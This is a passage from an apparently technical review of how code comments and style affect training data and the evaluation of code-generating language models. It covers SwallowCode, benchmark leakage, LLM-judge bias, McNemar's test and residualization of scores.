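| After removing files with syntax errors | 37.9 | 31.1 |
| After the linter filter | 39.5 | 33.2 |
| After the style rewrite | 48.6 | 41.1 |
| After the rewrite for self-contained, efficient code | 54.0 | 48.1 |
| Stack-Edu, for comparison | 37.0 | 32.0 |

Stack-Edu is a public dataset of code files that a classifier rated as educational. Models trained on SwallowCode score 17.0 points higher on HumanEval than models trained on Stack-Edu. Over half of this lead comes from the style rewrite, and most of the rest comes from the second rewrite.

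#### The linter filter and its comment penalty

Fujii and colleagues rated files out of 10 with pylint, a linter (a program that checks code for likely mistakes and poor style). They multiplied each rating by one minus the file's share of comments and kept files whose result was at least 7. A file rated 9 would fail if a quarter of it were comments, because 9 × 0.75 is 6.75.

This penalty mainly removes files that contain little besides comments. The published script counts Python's own tokens, and each comment line is a single token, however long it is. Docstrings don't count as comments. The script would calculate a comment share of about 7% for the commented `mean` function, although 60% of its lines are comments if the docstring is included.

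The linter filter raised the two scores by about 2 points each, but it removed a third of the files for many reasons. Fujii and colleagues didn't test the comment penalty separately, so the gain isn't evidence that heavy commenting harms a model.

#### The style rewrite

Next, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct evaluated each file against ten criteria based on Google's Python style guide and wrote an improved version. Some criteria are purely stylistic, such as descriptive names, docstrings, useful comments and tidy formatting. Type hints, which state what kind of value a function takes and returns, are also mostly stylistic in Python because they rarely affect how a program runs.

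Other criteria in the prompt affect the code itself, such as error handling and functions with a single clear purpose. Fujii and colleagues say that this stage doesn't change what the programs do, but adding error handling can change how a program responds to bad input. The model may also fix bugs. They checked a sample of the rewritten files for syntax errors but don't report running them to see whether they behave like the originals.

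So the gain of 7 to 9 points can't be attributed to comments, or even to style. Fujii and colleagues' other experiments make style alone a less likely cause. They had the same 70-billion-parameter model rate the original files by the same ten criteria and kept only those that scored 6 or more. A model trained on these files scored 39.5 on HumanEval and 34.0 on HumanEval+, almost the same as with the linter filter. Rewriting code to meet the criteria therefore raised scores much more than selecting human code that already rated well on them.

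There are at least two explanations, and the experiment doesn't separate them. The rewritten files may have had far more docstrings and type hints than even the best human-written files, which would make them more like HumanEval prompts. Or the larger model may have passed on some of its own programming knowledge.

Fujii and colleagues also replaced a tenth of the final dataset with files whose comments were in Japanese. The model then scored 53.3 on HumanEval and 48.7 on HumanEval+, both within a point of the original scores. This is the closest they come to changing comments alone, but 90% of the files still had English comments, so the model trained on many English docstrings.

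#### The rewrite for self-contained and efficient code

The second rewrite was meant to improve the substance of the code, because models trained on the restyled files often called functions that didn't exist or chose slow algorithms. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rewrote each file to run by itself, replaced inefficient algorithms and turned trivial files into more instructive examples.

Fujii and colleagues describe this stage as a change in meaning rather than style, and it added another 5 to 7 points. But its prompt also includes instructions to use clear names, a docstring, type hints and comments. The result is often a short, self-contained function with a docstring, much like a HumanEval problem. Some of the gain could come from that resemblance, even though most of the changes are not stylistic.

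### The benchmark without docstrings

Fujii and colleagues tested the style rewrite on MBPP, where it lowered the score by about 10 points. They attribute the drop to function names. MBPP's tests call functions by names such as `is_Power_Of_Two`, while the rewritten training data uses the standard Python style, `is_power_of_two`. A model trained on that data may solve the problem but give the function the standard name. The test then fails because it calls a function name that doesn't exist in the model's code.

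Coding style can directly affect scores on an execution-based benchmark through function names, because the tests call functions by name. Local variable names don't affect the results. HumanEval avoids this problem because its prompt already contains the function's first line.

The explanation is plausible, but Fujii and colleagues dropped MBPP from the study instead of correcting for the names. They could have given the model the first line of each function, or accepted either form of the name. A gain as large as the one on HumanEval would then have been good evidence of a general improvement. Without such a test, all the evidence that SwallowCode improves programming comes from one set of problems with docstring prompts. In a second experiment with another model, Qwen2-7B, SwallowCode led Stack-Edu by 10.3 points on the same problems.

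Fujii and colleagues also checked whether HumanEval problems had leaked into the data. They searched all 16.1 billion tokens for exact copies of the prompts and for texts with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8, meaning the two texts share at least 80% of their combined distinct elements. They found none, but a reworded version of a problem could easily fall below that threshold.

The model that rewrote the code could be another source of leakage. HumanEval dates from 2021 and Llama-3.3-70B's knowledge extends to December 2023, so the model may have seen the problems and reproduced parts of them. Fujii and colleagues used a newer benchmark to test for this with their mathematics dataset, where rewriting raised the score from 35.75 to 46.52, but they report no such test for code.

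### A gain that disappeared on new problems

Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, report a HumanEval gain that didn't carry over to new problems. They added the evol-instruct dataset to the fine-tuning data for Command R Refresh, a model from their company, Cohere. The model's scores rose by 9% on HumanEval and 2% on MBPP, but didn't change on LBPP, a newly written benchmark.

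An experiment with Evol-instruct shows that training data can raise HumanEval scores without a matching gain elsewhere. Evol-instruct consists of about 110,000 programming requests with answers from various models. Nobody had checked the answers for correctness. The experiment did not involve adding comments to the training data or restyling any code.

Many of the requests in evol-instruct closely resemble HumanEval problems. One HumanEval problem is to return the longest string in a list, choosing the first if there is a tie and returning `None` if the list is empty. Evol-instruct contains a function with the same name and a lightly reworded docstring, which a filter for exact copies would miss. Song and colleagues also used a version of evol-instruct to train their comment writer, but the comments it wrote described other programs, so any leakage would be indirect.

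LBPP was meant to avoid such overlap. People with experience in competitive programming wrote its 161 problems, and reviewers rejected about a third of the proposals for being unoriginal, too easy or ambiguous. A model can't have memorized problems that didn't exist when it was trained, so training should raise its score on them only if it has made the model better at programming.

A benchmark needs both new problems and a new format to show whether a model has merely become better at handling docstrings. The table shows the results to expect if only one thing about the model had improved.

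| Test | Programming in general | Handling of docstring prompts | Knowledge of HumanEval problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| HumanEval problems as plain requests | Rises | No change | Rises |
| New problems with docstring prompts | Rises | Rises | No change |
| New problems as plain requests | Rises | No change | No change |

The LBPP problems Matton and colleagues print as examples are plain requests, so the unchanged score fits both narrower explanations. Familiarity with the problems seems the more likely explanation, given the near-copies in evol-instruct.

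LBPP is also harder than HumanEval. The annotators had to write problems that a strong Cohere model couldn't solve, and Command R Refresh scored only 35% on LBPP, compared with 71% on HumanEval. Evol-instruct might have helped the model on easy problems but not on hard ones. With 161 problems, a score of 35% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so a small improvement could have gone undetected. Matton and colleagues report the result in a single sentence, without the scores before and after.

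Neither *Code Needs Comments* nor the SwallowCode paper reports a similar test on new programming problems. The LBPP result doesn't prove that their gains would disappear too, but it makes HumanEval weak evidence on its own.

### Filters that reward readable code

ByteDance's *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a filter that favors commented code but also uses many other criteria. The researchers had DeepSeek-V2-Chat rate about 222,000 files for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. They told it to count "a reasonable amount of comments" and descriptive docstrings in a file's favor, and large blocks of commented-out code against it. They then trained a smaller model to predict these ratings and used it to remove roughly the worst 10% of their GitHub files.

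The researchers acknowledge that the value of comments is disputed. Detailed comments may help a model understand code, but they may also take up space that could have gone to code. To show the danger of judging code by its appearance, they present a neat Python function with a long docstring that describes which message to print at each temperature. The function should print "Freezing" below zero, but it never does because the code checks whether the temperature is both below 0 and above 1.

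Seed-Coder's filter could make the same mistake, because it relies on a language model's rating of code that nobody has run. Moon and colleagues found that some LLM judges are more lenient towards programs with reassuring comments, and a filter with that bias would let more faulty but well-commented files into the training data. Seed-Coder's researchers compared DeepSeek's ratings with those of two other models and found them consistent, but all three could share the bias. Models trained on the filtered data did better on benchmarks than models trained on data that had only passed basic rules. The researchers didn't test the comment criterion separately, so its contribution is unknown.

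### Recent experiments with comments and rewriting

Developers have adopted rewriting before the effect of comments has been established. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used a Qwen model to rewrite all its raw Python code with the two SwallowCode prompts and one of NVIDIA's own. The training data described in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) includes rewritten code and code with added summaries and task descriptions.

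One experiment in *UltraData-Code* (2026) suggests that the best kind of training data depends partly on the benchmark. It compared training on rewritten code with training on synthetic textbook-style exercises, using 10 billion tokens of each. Training on rewritten code gave higher scores on HumanEval and HumanEval+, while training on the exercises gave a higher score on MBPP. Averaged over these three benchmarks and MBPP+, the scores were 45.9 for rewritten code and 43.9 for the exercises.

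The same study also tested whether putting a description next to its code helps. When each training example combined a textbook-style task with rewritten code from the same source, the average was 46.4. When the tasks and the code were in separate examples, it was 45.1. This gives some support to the idea that models learn from seeing words and matching code together, which is the main argument for comments. But the difference is small, and the descriptions were whole exercises rather than comments.

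Most experiments that change only the comments involve tasks other than writing code. *Fine-Tuning Code Language Models to Detect Cross-Language Bugs* (2025) trained models to find bugs in programs that combine several languages. Most models did better when trained on the commented dataset. For example, CodeT5+'s F1 score rose from 0.668 to 0.685, but CodeQwen1.5-7B got worse on another measure. If the test programs also had comments, the models may have benefited from reading those comments rather than from training on commented code. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* found that training with comments made little difference when the test code had none.

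*KG2Code* (2026) reports a larger effect on a system that answers factual questions by writing code. The system scored 62 to 66 when comments were removed from both the training data and the model's answers, and 68 to 76 when the code was removed and the comments were kept. The comments were part of the answer, so the model may have used them to work out its reply. The two versions also extracted the answer differently, so their scores are hard to compare.

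A direct test would train one model on programs with comments and another on the same programs without them, then compare their pass@1 on new problems in both docstring and plain-language form. Song and colleagues have come closest to this with Code Llama, finding a gain of 5.5 points with docstring prompts and a loss of 1.8 points on MBPP.

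## How to separate style from competence in a code evaluation

The safest way to keep comments from affecting a score is to grade programs by running them. Where that isn't possible, an evaluator can compare versions of the same program that differ only in style, convert every program to one style, rewrite the benchmark in many styles, or estimate the effect of style and subtract it. These methods are ordered roughly from strongest to weakest, because each relies on more assumptions than the one before.

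### Running the tests

Comments can't change the result of running a program, but a score based on that result is reliable only if the tests are good. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and collects examples of inadequate tests. When EvalPlus gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests, pass rates fell by up to 28.9% and some models changed rank. OpenAI audited tasks that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct answers.

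Flaws such as weak tests make a score less accurate, but they don't favor commented code. An incorrect program that passes weak tests would also pass them with its comments removed.

Tests don't measure whether code is readable, so an evaluator who cares about readability still needs a person or a model to read the code. Kadam recommends using an LLM judge for this only after calibrating it against human ratings and controlling for length and presentation. On one benchmark in the review, the correlation between model and human readability ratings was 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python.

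### A paired test on 300 tasks

Suppose a company uses an LLM judge to decide whether a model's programs are correct, and wants to know whether the model's comments affect the verdicts. It collects one program for each of 300 tasks, then copies each program and deletes the comments from the copy, because telling the model not to write comments could change the code. The judge then grades all 600 versions separately, with the same prompt.

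| | Accepted without comments | Rejected without comments |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted with comments | 150 | 30 |
| Rejected with comments | 12 | 108 |

The judge accepts 180 of the 300 programs (60%) with comments and 162 (54%) without them, a difference of six percentage points. The verdict changes on 42 tasks. The judge accepts 30 of these programs only with comments and 12 only without them, which gives the same difference: (30 − 12)/300 = 0.06.

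McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily produce this gap. It compares two yes-or-no results for the same items and uses only the items whose result changed. The other 258 tasks, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, carry no information about a difference between the two conditions. If comments had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, so the 42 changes should split roughly 21 to 21. The test measures how far the actual split is from even:

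χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of programs accepted only with comments and c the number accepted only without them. Subtracting 1 is a continuity correction, which allows for the fact that the counts are whole numbers while the chi-square distribution is smooth. The result is

χ² = (|30 − 12| − 1)² / (30 + 12) = 17² / 42 = 6.88

If the comments had no effect, a value of at least 6.88 would occur by chance about 0.9% of the time (p = 0.009). An approximate 95% interval for the difference is 1.8 to 10.2 points, so the comments probably had some effect, but its size is uncertain.

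*MameLoshnLM* (2026), which evaluates a Yiddish language model, uses an exact version of the test that treats each changed verdict as a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 in 42 fair tosses is 0.8%, almost the same answer. The exact version matters more with small numbers, and *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a software framework for evaluating models, switches to it when fewer than ten verdicts change. If only five change, even a five-to-nothing split gives p = 0.06, so no split could reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

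Pairing makes the test much more sensitive because it compares each program with itself, which removes the variation in how hard the tasks are to judge. If the company had treated 180 out of 300 and 162 out of 300 as results from two unrelated sets of programs, p would be about 0.14.

#### What counts as a style effect

The six-point difference is a style effect only if both versions of each program behave identically, so the company has to run them to check. It should also decide beforehand how large a gap would matter. If the models it compares are usually three points apart, a six-point effect could reverse their ranking.

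A judge may also give different verdicts on the same program from one run to the next. The company can measure this by grading the commented versions twice. If 35 verdicts change between those two runs, most of the 42 changes are probably noise. But noise doesn't favor either direction, so it wouldn't explain the 30-to-12 split.

To check whether the judge is reacting only to the added length, the company could also grade a version of each program that replaces the comments with a license notice of the same length.

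Even a real effect of comments can be useful. Suppose 150 of the 300 programs pass their tests and 150 fail. Both of these invented outcomes produce the 30-to-12 split:

| | Comments inform the judge | Comments make the judge lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs accepted only with comments | 26 | 16 |
| Wrong programs accepted only with comments | 4 | 14 |
| Correct programs accepted only without comments | 3 | 6 |
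| Wrong programs accepted only without comments | 9 | 6 |
| Net change in correct programs accepted | +23 | +10 |
| Net change in wrong programs accepted | −5 | +8 |
| Change in accuracy from the comments | +9.3 points | +0.7 points |

McNemar's test on the verdicts gives 6.88 in both cases, so the company needs the code's test results to tell them apart. It would be wrong to remove comments that raise accuracy by nine points just because they change the judge's verdicts.

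A judge that is unaffected by comments may also miss bugs, as one that accepts every program would. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) therefore measures both how often a judge keeps its verdict after an edit that shouldn't matter and how often it changes its verdict after one that should. In its tests, seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. With the judges set to be similarly stable, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the right answer. For code, the company could add a small bug to each correct program and check that the judge now rejects it.

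An evaluator who tries many edits on many models will get some low p-values by chance, on average one or two below 0.05 in every 30 tests. *The Hidden Cost of Readability* (Pan, Sun et al., 2025), a study of code formatting, corrects for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The procedure sorts the p-values and compares the smallest of 30 with 0.05 × 1/30, the next with 0.05 × 2/30, and so on. Every result up to the last one that meets its limit counts as significant. The company's p of 0.009 would not count if it were the only low value among 30.

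### Checking that an edit left behavior unchanged

Edits that researchers describe as behavior-preserving often change what the code does. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found 94 such edits in 28 publications. They implemented 39 of them, inspected up to 20 edited functions for each, and found that 23 changed the code's behavior.

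*Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) describes one way a common edit can go wrong. Replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop looks harmless:

```python
for i in range(5):
    if i == 2:
        continue
    print(i)
```

```python
i = 0
while i < 5:
    if i == 2:
        continue
    print(i)
    i += 1
```

The `for` loop prints 0, 1, 3 and 4. The `while` loop prints 0 and 1 and then runs forever, because `continue` skips the line that increases `i`.

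Changing comments is safer than rewriting loops, but it can still change what a program does, for example if the program displays its docstrings as help text. The evaluator should run the tests again after every edit. Each program must pass or fail as it did before, because an edit that accidentally fixes a bug also spoils the comparison. Tests can miss a change, so it also helps to run both versions on extra inputs. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* compares the printed output, the files each version writes and the exit status, a number that shows whether the program ended normally.

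### Stripping comments and normalizing layout

If comments mislead a judge, an evaluator can strip them from every answer before grading. An automatic formatter can also give all the programs the same spacing and indentation. An evaluator who takes these steps is assuming that comments and layout are irrelevant to the grade.

Removing comments often changes more than style, because some comments are directives to other software. A comment at the top of a Python file can declare its character encoding, and without it the program may not run. The comment `# type: ignore` makes a type checker skip a line, and a Go comment starting with `//go:build` controls which systems a file will compile for.

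Stripping docstrings can delete tests or break code. The HumanEval-style docstring for `mean` includes the line `>>> mean([2, 4, 6])` and the expected result, an example that Python's doctest tool can run as a test. A function that contains only a docstring is no longer valid Python once the docstring is removed.

A crude tool for stripping comments can damage the code itself. If it deletes everything after a hash sign, it will cut off a Python string such as `"#ff0000"`, a color code. In C++ it will delete `#include` lines, which load other code. A tool that parses the language can avoid both mistakes.

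Comments also record intentions that the code can't show. An empty catch block in Java looks like an oversight unless a comment explains that the programmer meant to ignore the error. *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025) removed comments from Java classes and ran an automatic quality checker, which flagged undocumented empty blocks and public methods. When language models rated the quality of the stripped classes, 38 scores fell and nine rose. The lower ratings may be fair, since documentation is part of quality, but the same drop in a correctness score would be a reason for concern.

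An evaluator who strips comments should therefore keep the directives and the docstring tests, and report the scores from both versions.

#### What happened when formatting was removed

Layout seems safer to normalize. In *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, Pan and colleagues removed indentation, line breaks and spaces wherever the language allowed, leaving the comments and syntax tree unchanged. They then had ten models fill in missing code in C++, C#, Java and Python, and ran the results against tests.

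Removing formatting caused no statistically significant drop in Pass@1 in any language. In a few cases Pass@1 rose significantly, as with GPT-4o in Python, from 66.4% to 71.5%. The largest drop was 4.2 points, for the small model Phi-3.5 in C++, from 16.9% to 12.7%. That is about a quarter of its score, so the lack of significance doesn't prove that formatting made no difference to that model. Python was also a mild test, because its syntax depends on indentation and line breaks, so only extra spaces could be removed.

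Removing only some of the formatting hurt one model more than removing all of it. Gemini-1.5 scored 67.9% in Java both with normal formatting and with all removable formatting gone, but 62.8% when only the line breaks were missing. Pan and colleagues suggest that partly formatted code is rarer in training data. An evaluator should therefore use a complete, standard style instead of removing one element at a time.

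A formatting tool should remove the formatting from code, rather than the model under test. In one study, Gemini-1.5's pass@1 on C++ fell from 67.2% to 11.1% when it was told to write code without formatting, largely because it deleted spaces that the language requires. The study covers models from 2023 to early 2025 and tests how formatting in the input affects the code they write, so an LLM judge might still prefer tidy code.

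Controlling the style of a benchmark's answers can also overcorrect. RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, required the preferred answer in each pair to be no longer than the other, to stop graders from succeeding by choosing the longer one. According to Chen and colleagues, the shorter answer was correct in 59.7% of pairs, so a grader could beat chance by always choosing it.

### Copies of a benchmark in different styles

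Normalization gives a result for one style, which may not hold for others. BenchPrism instead rewrites benchmarks in several styles. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) randomly varies the style of whole software projects.

The study uses 14 kinds of edit, such as renaming local variables, swapping the two branches of an `if` statement, and inserting code that never runs. For each copy of a project, its software picks three kinds at random and applies each to 70% of the suitable places in the files it selects. Four models then tried to fix 54 real bugs from two benchmarks. Each model worked in two harnesses, making 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark.

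An AI agent can fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next, so a single failure on rewritten code is weak evidence that the rewrite caused it. Mahmud and colleagues therefore ran the agents repeatedly on both the original and the rewritten code and compared the success rates. The share of bugs fixed fell by up to 6.7 percentage points on the rewritten code, and the drop was statistically significant in six of the 16 combinations.

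The results also depended on the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B was among the models least affected by the rewriting in one harness but the most affected in the other. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model's sensitivity to style in one harness will be the same in another.

This method assumes that the copies resemble code the models will meet in practice. Two of the edits break this assumption by planting decoys, such as an unused function named after a term in the bug report. The 6.7 points therefore include the effect of decoys but not of added comments, since none of the edits adds any. When decoys appeared in too many files, agents often noticed and restored the original project, so the researchers limited how many files received them.

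Edits are also riskier in a large project, because whether a change is safe can depend on code in another file. For example, rewriting a loop to use Python's built-in `next` breaks the program if the project has defined its own function with that name. Mahmud and colleagues applied each kind of edit throughout three projects with about 43,000 tests, and no test result changed. They also ran the relevant tests on each copy before giving it to an agent.

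An evaluator could test the effect of comments by making copies of the same code with no comments, a few or many, and writing the comments in several styles. The average change in score would show the typical effect, and the spread across styles would show how much the effect depends on style.

### Subtracting the predicted effect of style

Statistical adjustment corrects the scores without changing the programs. Style control does this for human votes. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar regression to evaluate reward models. It combines the difference between two answers' rewards with their differences in length, lists, headers and bold text. The style terms made a large difference when the preferences came from online voters or GPT-4, but very little when they came from trained experts.

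Residualization applies the same idea to individual scores:

adjusted score = s(x) − ĝ(φ(x))

The adjusted score is s(x) − ĝ(φ(x)), where x is a program, s(x) is its original score, φ(x) is a list of its surface features, and ĝ(φ(x)) is the score that a regression predicts from those features alone. If the reward model gives a program −0.7 and the regression predicts −0.8, the adjusted score is 0.1, so the program scored 0.1 higher than programs with similar surface features.

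Weon and Kang applied this to the smaller reward model's scores for their 1,412 MBPP programs. They predicted the scores from nine surface features using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small. To stop a program from influencing its own prediction, they split the problems into five groups and predicted each group's scores from the other four.

| Effect on the reward | Original | Adjusted for nine features | Adjusted for length only |
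|---|---|---|---|
| Adding comments to correct code | +0.083 | −0.041 | +0.620 |
| Adding comments to buggy code | +0.154 | +0.035 | +0.682 |
| Being correct, terse code | +0.158 | +0.160 | – |
| Being correct, commented code | +0.087 | +0.084 | – |

After adjusting for all nine features, the effects of adding comments were no longer distinguishable from zero. The 95% intervals run from −0.110 to +0.031 for correct code and from −0.030 to +0.102 for buggy code. These intervals still allow effects almost as large as some of the gaps between correct and buggy code, so Weon and Kang say only that the adjustment weakened the effect of comments.

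The regression barely changed the gaps between correct and buggy code, but the design made that almost inevitable. Every correct program has a buggy twin with nearly the same surface features, so the regression subtracts nearly the same amount from both. In an ordinary benchmark, correct and buggy programs may differ in their surface features, so the same adjustment could change the gaps more.

The adjustment also didn't make the reward model much better at recognizing correct code. The model scored the terse correct program higher than the commented buggy one 58.6% of the time, up from 50.7%, but scored the commented correct program higher than the terse buggy one only 55.0% of the time, down from 61.5%. The average of the two rose from 56.1% to 56.8%, so the adjustment mainly made the errors depend less on which program had the comments.

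#### Correcting for length alone

Adjusting only for length made the effect of comments about seven times larger for correct code and four times larger for buggy code. Longer programs tended to get lower rewards in these data, so the correction raised the rewards of long programs. The reward model already gave higher rewards to this style of commenting, which includes a docstring, and the correction added to that advantage.

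More flexible length corrections had the same problem. Weon and Kang tried a smooth curve and a set of decision trees, which left the effect on correct code at +0.477 and +0.334, respectively. Correcting for length can't account for this reward model treating a docstring differently from a plain comment of the same size.

#### Comments in other styles

The nine-feature correction worked only for the comment style the researchers had fitted it to. They applied it, without refitting, to three other kinds of edit. The table shows how each edit changed the reward for correct programs.

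| What the edit adds | Original | Correction fitted to the main style | Correction fitted to two styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment above the function, docstring listing arguments and return value, comment before `return` | −0.159 | +0.195 | – |
| Comment at the end of every statement | −1.150 | −0.185 | −0.578 |
| Docstring for the whole file and some blank lines | −0.340 | −0.695 | −1.024 |

The correction turned the penalty for the edit in the top row into a bonus, reduced the penalty for commenting every statement, and doubled the penalty for the file docstring. Fitting it to the main style and the one in the top row made the results for the other two styles worse.

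The main style and the edit in the top row are almost the same on the nine features but move the reward in opposite directions, so no correction based on those features could be right for both. In a real comparison, each model comments in its own way, so a correction fitted to one model's code could easily distort another's score.

#### When better programs have more comments

The most serious failure occurs when style and correctness are correlated. Suppose nearly all the correct programs in a sample have comments and nearly all the buggy ones don't. Even a judge that ignores comments will give the commented programs higher scores, because more of them are correct. In the regression, this looks the same as a bias toward comments, so the adjustment removes points that the programs got for being correct.

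Weon and Kang chose which versions of their programs to include so that the correct ones were always the commented ones, without changing any text. They used the reward model and the three Claude judges, whose scores had shown no dependence on surface features in the balanced sample. In theAI-graded scores for this new sample, surface features appeared to explain up to 71% of the variation in a judge's scores. Residualization then lowered the rate at which the graders preferred the correct program by 27 to 33 percentage points, although their original scores were as accurate as before.

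A baseline that uses only surface features can show that style predicts correctness in a sample, but not how much of a score is bias. In a simulation by Weon and Kang, harmful adjustments passed every check they had set for deciding whether to adjust a score. They conclude that evaluators should publish an adjusted score only alongside the original.

A stronger AI model may also comment more. If so, comparing versions of each program that differ only in style gives much better evidence of the effect of style than a regression across models.

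### What an evaluation report should state

Evaluators should report the comment density of each model's answers, including the unit and whether docstrings count as comments. Without this information, readers can't tell whether the models' commenting differed enough that it could have affected their scores.

If a person or a model graded the code, the report should give every model's score with and without comments. A six-point gain from comments affects a ranking only if the other models gain a different amount. The report should also explain how the evaluators removed the comments, what they kept, and how many programs they dropped because removing comments changed the test results.

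An evaluation that uses a model to grade code should report the model's name, its exact version and the full prompt. Readers need to know whether the prompt specified correctness or general quality, whether the grader had access to tests or a reference solution, and how many times it graded each program.

The evaluation report should compare the grader's verdicts with test results. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends giving the rates at which a judge accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones. If the sample includes several answers to each question, the margins of error should account for the tendency of answers to the same question to share mistakes.

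If comments make the judge more lenient in the 300-task example, the report might contain these entries. The densities and grading details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Comment density | 28% of tokens for this model and 6% for its rival, docstrings included |
| Programs accepted | 60% with comments, 54% without; difference 6 points (95% interval 1.8 to 10.2) |
| Removal of comments | Parser-based tool; directives and docstring tests kept; test results unchanged for all 300 programs |
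| Grader | Model name and version; full prompt in an appendix; correctness only; no access to tests; one verdict per version |
| Wrong programs accepted | 30.7% with comments, 25.3% without |
| Correct programs rejected | 10.7% with comments, 17.3% without |
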